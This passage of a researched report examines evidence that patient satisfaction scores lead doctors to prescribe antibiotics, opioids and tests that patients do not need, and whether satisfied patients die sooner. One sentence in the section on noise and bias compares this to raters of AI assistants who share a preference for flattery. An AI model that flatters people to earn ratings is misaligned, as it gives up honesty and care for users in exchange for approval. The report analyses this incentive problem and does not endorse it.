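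Missing answers distort a score only if the people who don't respond would have answered differently from those who do. Suppose again that 85% of a doctor's patients would give the top answer, but that unhappy patients are twice as likely to respond (40% against 20%). The score will then settle at about 74%, however many surveys the employer sends. If happy patients were more likely to respond, the score would be too high. Comparisons between doctors could still be fair if the bias were the same for all of them.

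The best available experiment is fairly reassuring about hospitals. In *Supplemental Items Reduce HCAHPS Response Rates*, Beckett, Hambarsoomian and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned patients within hospitals to versions of the survey with either 32 or 59 questions. The longer version lowered the response rate but did not change the scores, which suggests that patients put off by a longer form are much like those who complete it. The result is weaker evidence about the large majority who would ignore either version, and no evidence about whether a patient who has just been told "no" is more likely to respond.

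### Noise, bias and the cost of a refusal

Noise is chance variation between samples, and it shrinks as more people respond. Quadrupling the number of responses halves the standard error. A bias is a consistent error in one direction, so more responses only make the biased score more precise. The 5.1-point gain from phone surveys was a bias, and CMS could remove it because an experiment had measured it. If patients mark doctors down for justified refusals, that is also a bias, but the HCAHPS adjustments don't correct for it. Similarly, collecting more ratings of an AI assistant's answers would average out raters' inconsistency but not remove a shared preference for flattery.

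Bias in satisfaction scores is a more straightforward reason for professionals to avoid candor than noise is. If each refusal lowers the expected score, a doctor who refuses often will score lower on average, and surveying more patients will make that result more certain.

Noise in satisfaction scores affects doctors mainly by making them worry. When one angry rating can move a doctor from the 85th percentile to the 71st, avoiding anger seems worthwhile. A small sample makes the effect of refusing any one patient's request less predictable, but it doesn't increase the average loss unless angry patients are more likely to respond. Suppose a doctor has 120 patients and 30 of them respond at random. An angry patient has a one-in-four chance of responding and, if he does, lowers her score by 1/30. The expected loss is 1/120, the same as if all 120 responded.

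When a bonus depends on a cutoff score, the effect of noise depends on how close a doctor is to the cutoff. If scores were exact, a doctor well above it could refuse a few requests without risking the bonus, and one far below it would have no bonus to protect. With noise, the first doctor could lose the bonus and the second could win it, so both have a reason to avoid upsetting patients. For a doctor right at the cutoff, noise weakens that reason, because luck is more likely to outweigh any single rating.

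No study appears to have directly tested whether noisier scores make professionals less candid. The survey statistics show how much one rating can move a score, but not what the doctor or teacher did next. A direct test would randomly assign doctors to scores based on few or many answers, keep the bonus the same and compare how often they refused unjustified requests.

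## How patients rate clinicians who refuse their requests

Patients tend to give lower ratings to doctors who refuse their requests, but the size of the drop depends on what the patient asked for and how the doctor refused. Anthony Jerant and colleagues at the University of California (2018) studied 1,319 visits by 1,141 adults to 56 family physicians at one center. Patients reported what they had requested and whether they got it, and rated the visit on six questions from a CAHPS survey. According to I.M. Matters (2017), a newsletter for internists, patients asked for something in 68% of visits, most often a laboratory test. Doctors granted 1,441 of the 1,691 requests (85.2%), so each doctor refused an average of four or five.

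The researchers ranked patients by satisfaction, adjusting for factors such as health, personality and worry about health. Patients who did not get a referral they asked for ranked 19.75 percentile points lower than those who did. The gap was 20.36 points for new drugs other than painkillers and antibiotics, 10.72 for pain medication and 9.19 for laboratory tests. Refusing an antibiotic or an imaging test made no statistically significant difference.

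These gaps look larger than they are because most patients give high marks. Suppose 60 of 100 patients choose the best answer to all six questions, and another 15 choose the second-best answer to one question and the best answer to the rest. The 60 tie at the 70th percentile, the midpoint of their ranks, and the 15 tie at about the 33rd. Marking one question slightly lower therefore lowers a patient's rank by 37 percentile points, and a 20-point average gap could arise if about half the patients who heard a refusal marked one question lower. The percentiles also rank patients rather than doctors, so a doctor who refuses a new drug at one visit in ten would lower her patients' average rank by only about 2 points.

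Jerant's team studied patients at one center, who may not resemble patients elsewhere. Patients who left annoyed may also have been more likely to report that a hesitant doctor had refused. The team had no record of whether the requests were sensible, so some of the low ratings may have come from patients whose doctors wrongly withheld something useful.

### Ratings and antibiotics

Studies of colds and similar infections partly avoid that last problem. Viruses cause most of these illnesses, so a doctor who withholds an antibiotic is usually right. Kathryn Martinez and colleagues at the Cleveland Clinic (2018) examined ratings from 8,437 patients who consulted doctors through a telemedicine service. Of these patients, 66% received an antibiotic (Advisory Board, 2018). Receiving one was more strongly linked to satisfaction than any other characteristic of the patient or doctor.

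Some doctors on the service prescribed antibiotics to 19% of these patients and others to as many as 90%, according to NEJM's *Outpatient Antibiotic Prescribing Boosts Patient Satisfaction Scores, Rewarding Bad Medical Practice* (2018). Doctors who prescribed more tended to have better ratings, with a correlation of 0.41, so differences in prescribing could account for about 17% of the variation in ratings.

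*Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice* (Kambam, Salehian and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison at a company that trains its clinicians to avoid unnecessary antibiotics and to explain why. The study used 47,695 rated visits for colds and bronchitis, and excluded patients with other conditions that might have justified an antibiotic. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics at only 15% of the visits.

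| What the patient received | Five-star ratings, Martinez and colleagues | Five-star ratings, Kambam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | 90% | 97.7% |
| Another drug | 86% | 95.6% |
| No prescription | 72% | 92.4% |

In both services, most of the gap in ratings was between patients who received some drug and patients who received none. Clinicians who offered a cough medicine or nasal spray instead of an antibiotic scored 4 percentage points lower in the first service and 2 points lower in the second.

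Kambam and colleagues' counts give average ratings of 4.97 stars for visits with an antibiotic, 4.93 with another drug and 4.83 with no prescription. They doubt that such small differences mean much when 95% of all visits earn five stars. But patients on the earlier service could choose their doctor, and KETR (2018), a Texas radio station, reports that they paid attention to small differences in ratings. One-star ratings were also more common among patients who got no prescription, about one in 41 of whom gave one, compared with one in 700 of those who got an antibiotic.

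The training may have reduced the penalty for refusing, as Kambam and colleagues suggest. Their adjusted odds ratio was 2.56, compared with more than 3 in Martinez's study. The unadjusted figures support this less, because the odds of five stars were about 3.5 times as high with an antibiotic as with no prescription in the first service and 3.4 times as high in the second. Patients in the second service were more satisfied whatever they received.

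Mark Ashworth and colleagues at King's College London (2016) found a smaller difference when they compared about 7,800 general practices in England. They estimated that a practice prescribing 25% fewer antibiotics than average would have satisfaction scores 0.5% to 1% lower. Ashworth told Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors, that such a practice would fall 3 to 6 places out of 100 in the national ranking, because practices' scores are close together. The survey went to patients in general, few of whom had recently wanted an antibiotic, so satisfaction could be much lower among patients who were refused one even if the practice's overall score was only slightly lower.

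Guthrie, Malcolm and colleagues (2022), in *Associations Between Declining Antibiotic Use in Primary Care in Scotland*, followed 876 practices from 2012 to 2018. Following practices over time can show what happens when they change, which a comparison at a single time can't. The quarter of practices that cut antibiotics most reduced them by 30%, while the quarter that cut least increased them by 2%. After adjusting for each practice's earlier satisfaction score, the researchers found no link between the change in prescribing and satisfaction in 2017–18. For a difference in prescribing as large as that between the two groups, the margin of error runs from a fall in satisfaction of about 0.7 percentage points to a rise of 0.9. This rules out a large drop in satisfaction but is consistent with the lower end of Ashworth's estimate.

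Jerant found no significant drop in ratings when doctors refused antibiotics, but the study included only 107 antibiotic requests. If doctors refused those about as often as other requests, only about 16 patients were refused, too few to detect anything but a large effect. The telemedicine studies include thousands of patients but don't record who asked for antibiotics, so they count everyone who left without one, including people who never wanted one. The patients who received antibiotics may also have had different symptoms. The setting may matter too, since a patient who has seen the same family doctor for years has more reason to accept an explanation than someone rating a stranger after a nine-minute video call.

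Satisfaction also depends on what patients hope for. *Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?*, a study of outpatients with coughs in several countries, reports that 95% were satisfied with their visit. Patients who expected or asked for an antibiotic were no less satisfied than others, but those who hoped for one had about 60% lower odds of being satisfied if they did not get it. If only disappointed patients give lower ratings, the penalty will look larger in studies that include more of them. *Antibiotic use for acute respiratory tract infections (ARTI) in primary care*, a research review, cites surveys in which anywhere from 10% to 74% of people expected an antibiotic.

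### Whether requests change what doctors prescribe

Kravitz, Epstein and colleagues (2005), in *Influence of patients' requests for direct-to-consumer advertised antidepressants*, sent actors posing as patients to doctors' offices. This allowed them to separate the effect of a request from the effect of the illness behind it, which surveys of real patients cannot do. The actors made 298 unannounced visits to 152 family physicians and general internists in California and New York. The doctors had agreed to take part but did not know when an actor would come, and they suspected one at only 13% of the visits.

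Some actors described major depression, and others described an adjustment disorder, an excessive reaction to a stressful event such as a divorce. The researchers randomly assigned them to mention a commercial and ask for Paxil by name, to mention a television program and ask about medication in general, or to ask for nothing.

| What the actor asked for | Received an antidepressant, major depression | Received an antidepressant, adjustment disorder |
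|---|---|---|
| Paxil by name | 53% | 55% |
| Medication in general | 76% | 39% |
| Nothing | 31% | 10% |

Because the requests were randomly assigned, they must have caused the differences. They improved care for major depression. Doctors offered minimally acceptable care (an antidepressant, a mental health referral or a follow-up within two weeks) to 98% of the actors who made a general request and 56% of those who made none. The benefit is doubtful for adjustment disorder. Kravitz said in NIH's *Actor-Patients' Requests for Medications Boost Prescribing for Depression* (2005) that no evidence supported antidepressants for that condition and that prescribing them for it was at the margin of what is appropriate.

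A request can inform a doctor or pressure them. An actor who mentioned a program about depression gave the doctor a reason to consider the condition, and doctors recorded a mental health diagnosis more often after a request. Among actors portraying adjustment disorder, doctors recorded one for 50% of those who asked for medication and 18% of those who did not.

However, pressure alone can change what doctors prescribe. *Study finds patient pressure can sway antibiotic prescribing*, from the University of Minnesota's infectious disease center, CIDRAP, describes an experiment in which doctors read about a patient who had either high or low expectations of getting an antibiotic. Both groups put the chance of a bacterial infection at around 40%, but doctors who read the high-expectation version were more willing to prescribe. In an experiment with videos, McKinlay, Trachtenberg and colleagues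 (2014) also found that patients' requests for the opioid oxycodone and the painkiller Celebrex substantially changed what doctors chose. No characteristic of the patient, the doctor or the workplace predicted which doctors would agree.

None of these experiments rewarded doctors for satisfaction scores, so they show that doctors give in to patients' requests but not that surveys make them give in more often.

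Doctors may also give in to demands that patients never made. In the cough study, clinicians' impressions of what patients wanted predicted prescribing far better than what the patients said they wanted. Patients who asked outright for an antibiotic were no more likely to get one. The clinicians' guesses about which patients were satisfied matched the patients' answers hardly more often than chance. Doctors who prescribe to protect their ratings may therefore often be prescribing to patients who would have been satisfied without the drug.

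### Refusing well

If patients mainly resent how doctors refuse, doctors could stay candid and keep their ratings by learning better ways to refuse. Jerant and colleagues proposed studying such training, according to Psychiatric News (2017).

*Media, messages, and medication* describes three common techniques. A doctor can offer a substitute, such as an exercise program for a patient whose fatigue probably comes from stress. A doctor can agree to try the patient's preferred treatment later if the problem doesn't improve by a certain date. Or a doctor can promise to stay in touch, for example by calling in a few days.

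The actors who asked for antidepressants rated doctors who used these techniques more highly than doctors who rejected or ignored the request. According to Time, it mattered most that the patient felt the doctor had heard her concerns and taken them seriously.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the trial as a whole because the researchers randomly assigned the requests but not the doctors' responses. Doctors who refused gracefully may have been better liked for other reasons. All 18 actors were middle-aged white women. They were not ill and lost nothing when a doctor refused, so they may have been easier to console than real patients in distress.

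Trials of ways to reduce antibiotic prescribing provide a better test, because researchers assign clinicians or patients to groups. *Reduction of antibiotic prescriptions for acute respiratory tract infections in primary care* (Köchling, Löffler and colleagues, 2018) reviewed such trials and found only four that reported outcomes such as satisfaction or recovery. In one, 76% of patients in the intervention group were at least very satisfied, compared with 63% in the other group. Another trial modestly reduced prescribing for coughs and bronchitis, by about 2.5 percentage points.

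A patient can be satisfied with a well-explained refusal and still be ill for longer. Patients of doctors who had taken communication training needed more days to get over their symptoms. In a different trial, 1.4% of patients who left without an antibiotic came back within 30 days, compared with 0.4% in the group without the intervention. Neither result shows serious harm, and Guthrie and colleagues found none in Scotland, where hospital admissions for infection rose least among the practices that had cut antibiotics most.

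Doctors can also use watchful waiting, often by writing a prescription and asking the patient to fill it only if the illness persists. *Systematic review of patient-oriented interventions to reduce unnecessary use of antibiotics* reports mixed effects on satisfaction. Two British trials found lower satisfaction with delayed prescriptions than with immediate ones, though only one of the differences was statistically significant. A New Zealand trial found slightly higher satisfaction, which could have been chance, and a Spanish trial found no significant difference. In another British trial, patients who received an explanatory booklet were slightly less satisfied, but that could also have been chance.

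A delayed prescription is also only a partial refusal. The patient can still get the drug, and the doctor may not have been fully frank about how unlikely it is to help. Patients who accept a delayed prescription might therefore react quite differently to an outright refusal.

Explaining a refusal takes time, and the evidence on how much extra time helps is inconsistent. CIDRAP's *Telemedicine study raises stewardship concerns* (2019) describes a study of children's telemedicine visits in which longer visits earned better ratings only when the doctor did not prescribe an antibiotic. In those visits, each additional six seconds raised the odds of a five-star rating by 3%, which compounds to about a third for an extra minute. Kambam and colleagues found a much smaller gain of about 3% per minute, which did not differ significantly according to what the clinician prescribed.

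The children's study covered 12,842 visits, and doctors prescribed antibiotics at 55% of them, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Telehealth pediatric visits more likely to rate 5 stars*. Parents were more likely to give five stars when their child was prescribed an antibiotic. Yet pediatricians prescribed antibiotics less often than other doctors and had 50% higher odds of a five-star rating. Parents may trust a specialist in children more, or pediatricians may have had more practice explaining to parents why a cold needs no antibiotic.

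## Pressure on clinicians to prescribe and the hospital pain questions

Some refusals lower a doctor's ratings, but this harms patients only if doctors start giving them things they shouldn't have. Asking doctors is the simplest way to find out whether they do this.

*Impact of patient satisfaction ratings on physicians and clinical care* (Zgierska, Rabago and Miller, 2014) is an analysis of an online survey that a state medical society ran in 2012. Its lead author is the addiction specialist who worried about saying no to opioids. The society invited about 4,000 doctors and sent six reminders, but only 155 (3.9%) replied, more than half of them emergency physicians. Of the 131 who answered the questions about satisfaction surveys, 58.8% said part of their pay depended on the results, and 19.8% said their job had been directly threatened because of them.

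| What doctors said they had done at least once because of satisfaction surveys | Share of 131 doctors |
|---|---|
| Ordered an inappropriate test | 55.0% |
| Prescribed an inappropriate antibiotic | 51.1% |
| Prescribed an inappropriate opioid | 48.1% |
| Admitted a patient to the hospital | 33.6% |
| Performed an unneeded procedure | 17.6% |
| Performed an unnecessary operation | 0% |

More than half the doctors marked the question about operations as not applicable. The other answers don't show whether a doctor gave in once or gives in every week. When the society asked how often scores led doctors to give inappropriate care, 13.7% answered "often," 34.4% "sometimes," 27.5% "rarely" and 24.4% "never." One doctor admitted giving drug seekers a few pain pills instead of turning them away, as before, and another said they would rather be fired than practice bad medicine.

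The low response rate is a bigger problem than the small number of replies. The 63 doctors who admitted to an inappropriate opioid prescription were 1.6% of those invited. The true share could be anywhere from about 2%, if none of the doctors who didn't respond had done the same, to about 98%, if all of them had. It is presumably far from both extremes, but the survey can't show where. The society wrote the questionnaire after members complained about satisfaction scores, and doctors with a grievance had the most reason to fill it in. Zgierska and colleagues even consider that many of the respondents may have been poor doctors whom the ratings had correctly identified.

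Doctors also find it hard to know why they did something. A doctor who orders a needless scan may be worried about a lawsuit as well as a complaint, but the survey's questions covered only satisfaction scores. Blaming the scores may also be more comfortable than admitting they gave in. But these doctors were confessing to bad practice, which people usually underreport. More than half of them did not know their percentile rank, so many may have been reacting to the idea of a score rather than to a particular result.

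Other surveys of doctors have similar weaknesses. *The effect of patient satisfaction scores on physician job satisfaction and burnout* surveyed 107 doctors, almost all of them rehabilitation doctors or anesthesiologists. Recipients viewed the emailed invitation 1,116 times, but only 75 doctors completed the survey that way. The other 32 came through a website. Of the 107 doctors, 77% said their employer tracked satisfaction scores.

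In interviews for *Clinical perspectives on hospitals' role in the opioid epidemic*, several clinicians named Medicare's payment policy as a cause of inappropriate opioid use. One hospital doctor recalled that everybody focused on avoiding a "not satisfied" answer about pain. The same doctor also blamed the practice of recording pain as if it were a vital sign.

### The rise and removal of the pain questions

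HCAHPS originally had three questions about pain. The first determined which patients should answer the other two. Those patients reported how often their pain was well controlled and how often the staff did everything they could to help with it. A doctor who had good reason to withhold an opioid could therefore lose points on both questions, since the patient might still be in pain and might think the staff could have done more.

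Medicare began publishing hospitals' pain scores in 2008 and using them to calculate hospital payments in 2012, according to CMS. Pain was one of eight topics in the payment formula, so little money depended on it. Under the assumptions used earlier for nurse communication, a hospital with $100 million in base payments would have gained about $125,000 by going from 0 to the full 10 points for pain.

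Hospitals could still pass the pressure on to individual doctors. In a question-and-answer session published by Quality Reporting Center (2016), a participant said that many hospitals used HCAHPS to compare their own units. The reply was that the survey isn't valid for that purpose because its questions aren't about a particular unit, nurse or doctor.

In 2013 the American Medical Association called on CMS to stop using the pain scores until someone had shown that they measured quality accurately. In April 2016, Physicians for Responsible Opioid Prescribing wrote to CMS that the questions had encouraged aggressive opioid use in the hospital and at discharge, according to BioCentury's *Group asks CMS to remove pain questions from hospital survey* (2016). The American Hospital Association had also urged CMS to suspend using the questions in payment while it looked into the concern (AHA, 2016).

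CMS proposed to do so that July and issued the final rule on November 1. In its press release, CMS (2016) said there was "no empirical evidence of such an effect" but that it wanted to remove any financial pressure doctors might feel to overprescribe. In a fact sheet the same day, CMS said it was acting "in an abundance of caution" and knew of no scientific study linking the pain scores to opioid prescribing, although a study published that year had found a small link. The change took effect with payments for fiscal year 2018, which began in October 2017. CMS kept publishing the pain scores because they were the only nationally comparable data on how well hospitals managed pain.

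CMS then rewrote the questions to ask about communication instead of pain control, starting with patients discharged in January 2018 (CMS, 2017). Patients reported how often staff talked with them about how much pain they had and how to treat it. A doctor could now refuse an opioid and still earn a top answer by discussing the pain and the alternatives.

Within months, CMS proposed dropping the new questions too, following a recommendation from the White House commission on the opioid crisis (Fierce Healthcare, *CMS proposes nixing pain-management questions from HCAHPS in response to opioid epidemic*). CMS said that even questions about communication could pressure staff to prescribe more opioids. It originally planned to remove them starting with patients discharged in January 2022 (The Beryl Institute, 2023).

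Congress then passed the SUPPORT Act of 2018, a broad law on opioids. It barred Medicare from publishing scores based on the new questions or using them in payment, according to HFMA, an association of health care finance managers. CMS removed the questions from the survey starting with patients discharged on October 1, 2019, and its *HCAHPS Update Training* (2019) cites the Act as the reason.

The U.S. Pain Foundation, a patient group, opposed the rewording and stressed in an article about it how much pain control matters to patients and their families. Removing the questions has made it harder for researchers to identify hospitals that undertreat pain.

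### Hospitals that prescribe more opioids

Jay Lee and colleagues at the University of Michigan (2017) tested the complaint by comparing 47 Michigan hospitals, where 31,481 patients had surgery between 2012 and 2014. They divided the hospitals into five groups by the average amount of opioids patients obtained in the 30 days after discharge. According to HealthExec's *Prescribing more opioids won't affect HCAHPS scores*, the average was below 356 milligrams of morphine or its equivalent in the lowest group and above 465 in the highest. These amounts equal about 47 and 62 small oxycodone tablets.

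The magazine The Hospitalist reports that 69.5% of patients in the lowest-prescribing group said their pain was always well controlled, compared with 69.1% in the highest-prescribing group. The groups' scores for the pain dimension were 1.9 and 1.4 out of 10, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant. Adjusting for patients' other illnesses and long-term opioid use did not change the result, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

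Given the margins of error, the true difference could be 3 or 4 percentage points in either direction. All the patients had the same insurer, and the study counted only opioids obtained after discharge, while the survey questions were about pain during the stay. A hospital could give opioids freely on the ward and sparingly at discharge, or the reverse.

Jena, Goldman and Karaca-Mandic (2016) studied many more hospitals and found a small link between pain-control scores and new opioid use. Their data covered 623,957 stays by Medicare patients at 2,512 hospitals in 2011, excluding patients who had filled an opioid prescription in the previous 60 days. Patients filled an opioid prescription within a week of discharge after 14.9% of the stays. The rate was 0.89 percentage points higher at a hospital at the 75th percentile for pain control than at one at the 25th, or about one extra patient in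 112.

That is a small part of the variation between hospitals, whose rates ranged from 10.5% at the 10th percentile to 20.0% at the 90th. The link doesn't necessarily mean that opioids raised the scores, since hospitals that take pain seriously may both prescribe more opioids and treat pain better in other ways. Medicare's payment formula can't explain much of the link either, because the link existed the year before the formula took effect, although the scores were already public. Lee's 47 hospitals were too few to rule out a link this small, so the two studies do not contradict each other.

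Even a small increase in prescribing may matter to patients. Jena and colleagues found that 42.5% of those who filled an opioid prescription within a week of leaving the hospital filled another opioid prescription more than 90 days after discharge, though some presumably still needed it.

### Patients who receive opioids

Studies of individual patients give mixed results. *Prescription Opioid Use and Satisfaction With Care Among Adults With Musculoskeletal Conditions* (Sites, Harrison and colleagues, 2018) used a national survey of 19,566 adults with conditions such as arthritis and joint pain. It counted as opioid users the 2,564 people who had received opioid prescriptions in at least two of three six-month periods. The satisfaction score combined four questions about communication with an overall rating of care, and patients in the top quarter of scores were classed as "highly satisfied".

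Before adjustment, opioid users were no more likely than others to be highly satisfied (odds ratio 0.97). After adjustment for age, sex, race, weight, health and pain, their odds of being highly satisfied were 32% higher. If 25% of nonusers were highly satisfied, about 31% of comparable users would be.

The adjustment makes such a difference because the users were much sicker. Half of them rated their health as fair or poor, compared with a fifth of nonusers, and three-quarters had moderate to extreme pain, compared with under a third. Poor health tends to lower ratings, so a fair comparison has to adjust for it. But opioids can also affect pain and health, and if long-term use made some patients worse, the adjustment would hide part of the drug's harm and make users look more satisfied than they were. When Sites and colleagues instead matched each user with a similar nonuser, only moderate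 users (five to nine prescriptions) were significantly more satisfied.

The study also left out what patients had asked for. Some opioid users may have been satisfied because they had found a doctor willing to prescribe, and some nonusers had never wanted an opioid. The study therefore can't show how patients react to a refusal. Jerant's study did look at requests, and patients who were refused pain medication gave lower ratings.

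*Inpatient Opioid Receipt and Care Experiences for Vaginal Delivery* (2022) compared women who did and did not receive opioids during 5,259 hospital stays for childbirth, after weighting the two groups to make them similar. The stays took place between 2011 and 2016 at eight hospitals in one Midwestern system. The groups' answers to the two old pain questions did not differ significantly, but women who received opioids were 5 percentage points more likely to rate the hospital 10 out of 10. The drugs may have improved the stay, or attentive nurses may have both offered more pain relief and earned better ratings. The women's average pain was only 2.1 out of 10, so the result may not apply to patients recovering from major surgery.

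*Institutional Reductions in Opioid Prescribing Following Hip Arthroscopy* describes a hospital that adopted a new pain protocol for keyhole hip surgery. The average prescription fell by 56.5%, from the equivalent of 33 small oxycodone tablets to about 15. Patients' average rating of their pain control hardly changed, from 4.78 to 4.76 out of 5. Only 25 patients rated their care after the change, so the true average could have fallen by about a quarter of a point. But even a study this small would probably have detected strong resentment at receiving fewer pills.

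These studies all test whether opioids go with higher ratings, but the complaint is that the ratings caused more prescribing. That could be true even if opioids don't raise scores, because doctors may wrongly believe they do. And if the pain questions had raised prescribing equally at every hospital, comparing hospitals would show no effect. So CMS was right that it had little evidence for the complaint, but there was also little evidence against it.

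### The scores and the opioid epidemic

HCAHPS did not start the epidemic, because opioid use rose rapidly from 1999 and hospitals only began using the survey in October 2006. Use peaked in 2010 at 782 milligrams of morphine equivalent per person, two years before the scores affected payment, according to *Trends in Prescription Analgesic Use Among Adults With Musculoskeletal Conditions*. It then fell to 640 milligrams in 2015, while the pain scores still affected payment.

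Other early causes included drug companies' aggressive marketing of opioids to doctors and the standards for managing pain that the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, introduced in 2001. Hospitals came to treat pain as a "fifth vital sign" alongside blood pressure and temperature. *Perioperative Pain Management and Opioid Stewardship* notes that the standards reflected a mistaken view of how addictive opioids are.

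Satisfaction scores were probably a minor cause of the opioid epidemic, if they were a cause at all. Even if the entire link in Jena's figures came from hospitals chasing better ratings, new opioid use after discharge would be 6% higher at a hospital at the 75th percentile than at one at the 25th, whereas opioid use per person nearly quadrupled between 1999 and 2010. The 6% is only a rough guide to the scores' total effect, which could be larger. It leaves out any pressure that affected all hospitals equally, and employers' own satisfaction surveys may have added to that pressure.

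It is also unclear whether removing the pain questions changed prescribing. Opioid use fell by about 4% a year from 2010 to 2015, then by about 10% a year until 2017, when it reached 513 milligrams per person. The faster decline overlaps with the removal of the pain scores from payment. If CMS used the same delay between surveys and payments as it does now, patients discharged in 2016 were the first whose answers about pain no longer affected payment. But hospitals could not have known this for the first half of that year, and states and federal agencies were also trying to reduce prescribing in other ways. The final removal, in October 2019, came months before the pandemic disrupted hospital care. A better test would compare prescribing at hospitals in the payment program with that at exempt hospitals, before and after each change.

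There are reasons to expect CMS's changes to have a small effect. Most of the doctors in Zgierska's survey worked in emergency departments, and HCAHPS covers only patients admitted to the hospital. So the scores these doctors worried about came mainly from other surveys, which CMS did not change. Hospitals also still earn money for a high overall rating, the only measure on which the women who received opioids in childbirth gave better scores.

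## Patient satisfaction, mortality and quality of care

If doctors please patients with drugs and tests they don't need, satisfied patients might end up in worse health than dissatisfied ones. In *The Cost of Satisfaction*, Fenton, Jerant and colleagues (2012) looked for this difference using data from a survey of American households that interviews the same people over two years. They studied 51,946 adults who had seen a doctor in the past year. For the 36,428 who joined the survey between 2000 and 2005, they also had death records through the end of 2006.

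People reported how often in the past 12 months their doctors and other clinicians listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them. They also rated all their health care from 0 to 10. The researchers combined the five answers into one score and divided people into four groups, from least to most satisfied. They adjusted for age, sex, race, education, income, insurance, smoking, chronic diseases, self-reported health and the amount of care used in the first year.

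| Outcome | Most satisfied quarter compared with the least satisfied | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Total health spending in the second year | 8.8% higher | 1.6% to 16.6% higher |
| Prescription drug spending in the second year | 9.1% higher | 2.3% to 16.4% higher |
| Hospital admission (odds ratio) | 1.12 | 1.02 to 1.23 |
| Emergency department visit (odds ratio) | 0.92 | 0.84 to 1.00 |
| Death (hazard ratio) | 1.26 | 1.05 to 1.53 |

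A hazard ratio compares how fast people in two groups die, so 1.26 means a 26% higher death rate. Over an average of 3.9 years, 3.8% of the sample died, so a 26% difference amounts to roughly one extra death per 100 people. The risk did not rise steadily with satisfaction. The two middle groups had hazard ratios of 1.08 and 1.02, and neither differed significantly from the least satisfied group.

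Fenton and colleagues suggested that satisfied patients may receive more care that does them little good and suffer its side effects. They cited earlier research in which doctors whose pay depended more on satisfaction were more likely to order advanced scans for acute low back pain. They proposed weakening these incentives so that doctors would feel freer to tell the truth about subjects such as substance abuse or the risks of a treatment the patient wants.

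However, the researchers had no record of what patients asked for, whether doctors agreed or whether the care was necessary. No doctor's pay depended on this survey, either. The study is therefore evidence only about whether satisfied patients fare worse, not about whether satisfaction scores change what doctors do.

An alternative explanation is that very sick people see their doctors often, grow attached to them and then die of their illnesses. The researchers replied that the most satisfied patients reported better health than the others, with 27.9% calling their health excellent, compared with 15.7% of the least satisfied. When the researchers excluded 5,754 people in poor health, based on self-rated health and number of chronic diseases, the hazard ratio for death rose to 1.44.

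### Deaths that medical care could have prevented

Xu, Buta and colleagues (2015) reanalyzed the same data in *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient-Reported Care Experiences and Mortality*, separating deaths that good medical care can prevent from those it can't, such as deaths from advanced pancreatic cancer. They reported that satisfaction predicted the unpreventable deaths but not the preventable ones. If so, differences in medical care probably don't explain the link.

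The figures support this less clearly than the summary does. *Can patients be satisfied to death?* (Hays, 2015), a talk by one of the researchers on the reanalysis, gives hazard ratios of 1.26 for unpreventable deaths and 1.23 for preventable ones. These are almost the same, but the second is not statistically significant because only 21% of the 1,287 deaths, about 270, were preventable. The reanalysis therefore doesn't show that the link is missing for preventable deaths. But the link is at least as strong for unpreventable deaths, where care should matter least, which suggests that something besides care explains part of it. This isn't conclusive, since excessive treatment can shorten the life of someone with an incurable disease.

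Xu and colleagues also found that more than half of respondents were in a different quarter of the satisfaction ranking a year later. Random movement would have shifted three-quarters of them, so one year's answers are a poor guide to longer-term satisfaction. Yet more than half of the deaths came more than two years after the survey. Random changes like these usually hide a real link rather than create a false one, so they don't explain the higher mortality. But if pleasing patients is dangerous, people who stay very satisfied should be in the most danger. According to Hays, people in the top quarter in both years had a death rate 9% higher than people in the bottom quarter in both years, a difference that could easily be chance.

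Of the five questions, only the one about time predicted mortality on its own. Patients who said their doctors always spent enough time with them had a death rate 17% higher than other patients. The hazard ratios for listening and respect were 0.98 and 1.05, close to no difference. Doctors may spend more time with patients they are worried about, sometimes for reasons that a count of chronic diseases misses. That would link satisfaction to death even if no treatment was harmful. One significant result among five questions is also weak evidence.

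### The larger follow-up study

Several members of the original team studied the question again with more data. In *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample*, Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues (2019) used the same household survey but included data through 2015, for a total of 92,952 adults. They counted deaths that relatives or others reported during each person's two years in the survey, 907 in all, and adjusted the comparison in three stages.

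| Adjustment | Odds ratio for death, most satisfied quarter compared with the least | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, race, education, income, region and insurance | 0.91 | 0.73 to 1.14 |
| The same, plus self-reported health | 1.57 | 1.25 to 1.98 |
| The same, plus smoking, chronic diseases and use of care | 1.59 | 1.26 to 2.02 |

When the researchers adjusted only for demographics, satisfied patients were no more likely to die than dissatisfied ones. After they also adjusted for self-reported health, the risk of death rose with satisfaction. Relative to the least satisfied quarter of patients, it was 1.28 in the second quarter, 1.43 in the third and 1.57 in the most satisfied. The new sample includes the years that the 2012 study used, so this result doesn't independently confirm the earlier one.

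Critics had blamed the original finding on too little adjustment for illness, but Jerant and colleagues pointed out that in this analysis the link emerged after adjusting for illness. That is a fair answer to those critics, but it also means the finding depends almost entirely on whether it was right to adjust for self-reported health.

The link between satisfaction and mortality appeared only in women. Women in the study generally had about half the odds of dying of men of the same age and background, but this advantage disappeared among the most satisfied patients. The researchers had not predicted this difference between the sexes, and they tested at least six other characteristics in the same way. If none of the seven mattered, the chance of at least one result this strong would be about 7%. The researchers suggest that women may be more exposed to unneeded care because they use more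 care, but call this speculative. *Healthcare Experiences Are Associated with Colorectal Cancer Mortality*, a study of 5,135 older Americans, likewise found a link only in certain racial groups.

The follow-up also compared 2000–2005 with 2006–2015 and found no significant change in the link. During the later period, Medicare and many employers tied money, or more money, to satisfaction scores. If those payments had led doctors to give patients harmful care, the link should have grown stronger. This is only modest evidence against the idea, because the study could have missed a small change and few of its respondents would have had doctors with large bonuses at stake.

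The link may also be too strong for unneeded care to explain. Hays objected that the 2012 estimate made good care experiences look more dangerous than major chronic diseases. In the follow-up, being very satisfied was associated with 59% higher odds of death, and smoking with 79% higher odds. If 10% of the most satisfied patients received a harmful treatment that the least satisfied avoided, those patients would have to die at about seven times the normal rate to raise the whole group's risk by 59%. Some opioid prescriptions and operations might be that dangerous for some patients, but an unneeded scan or course of antibiotics rarely is.

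### How adjusting for self-reported health can reverse a result

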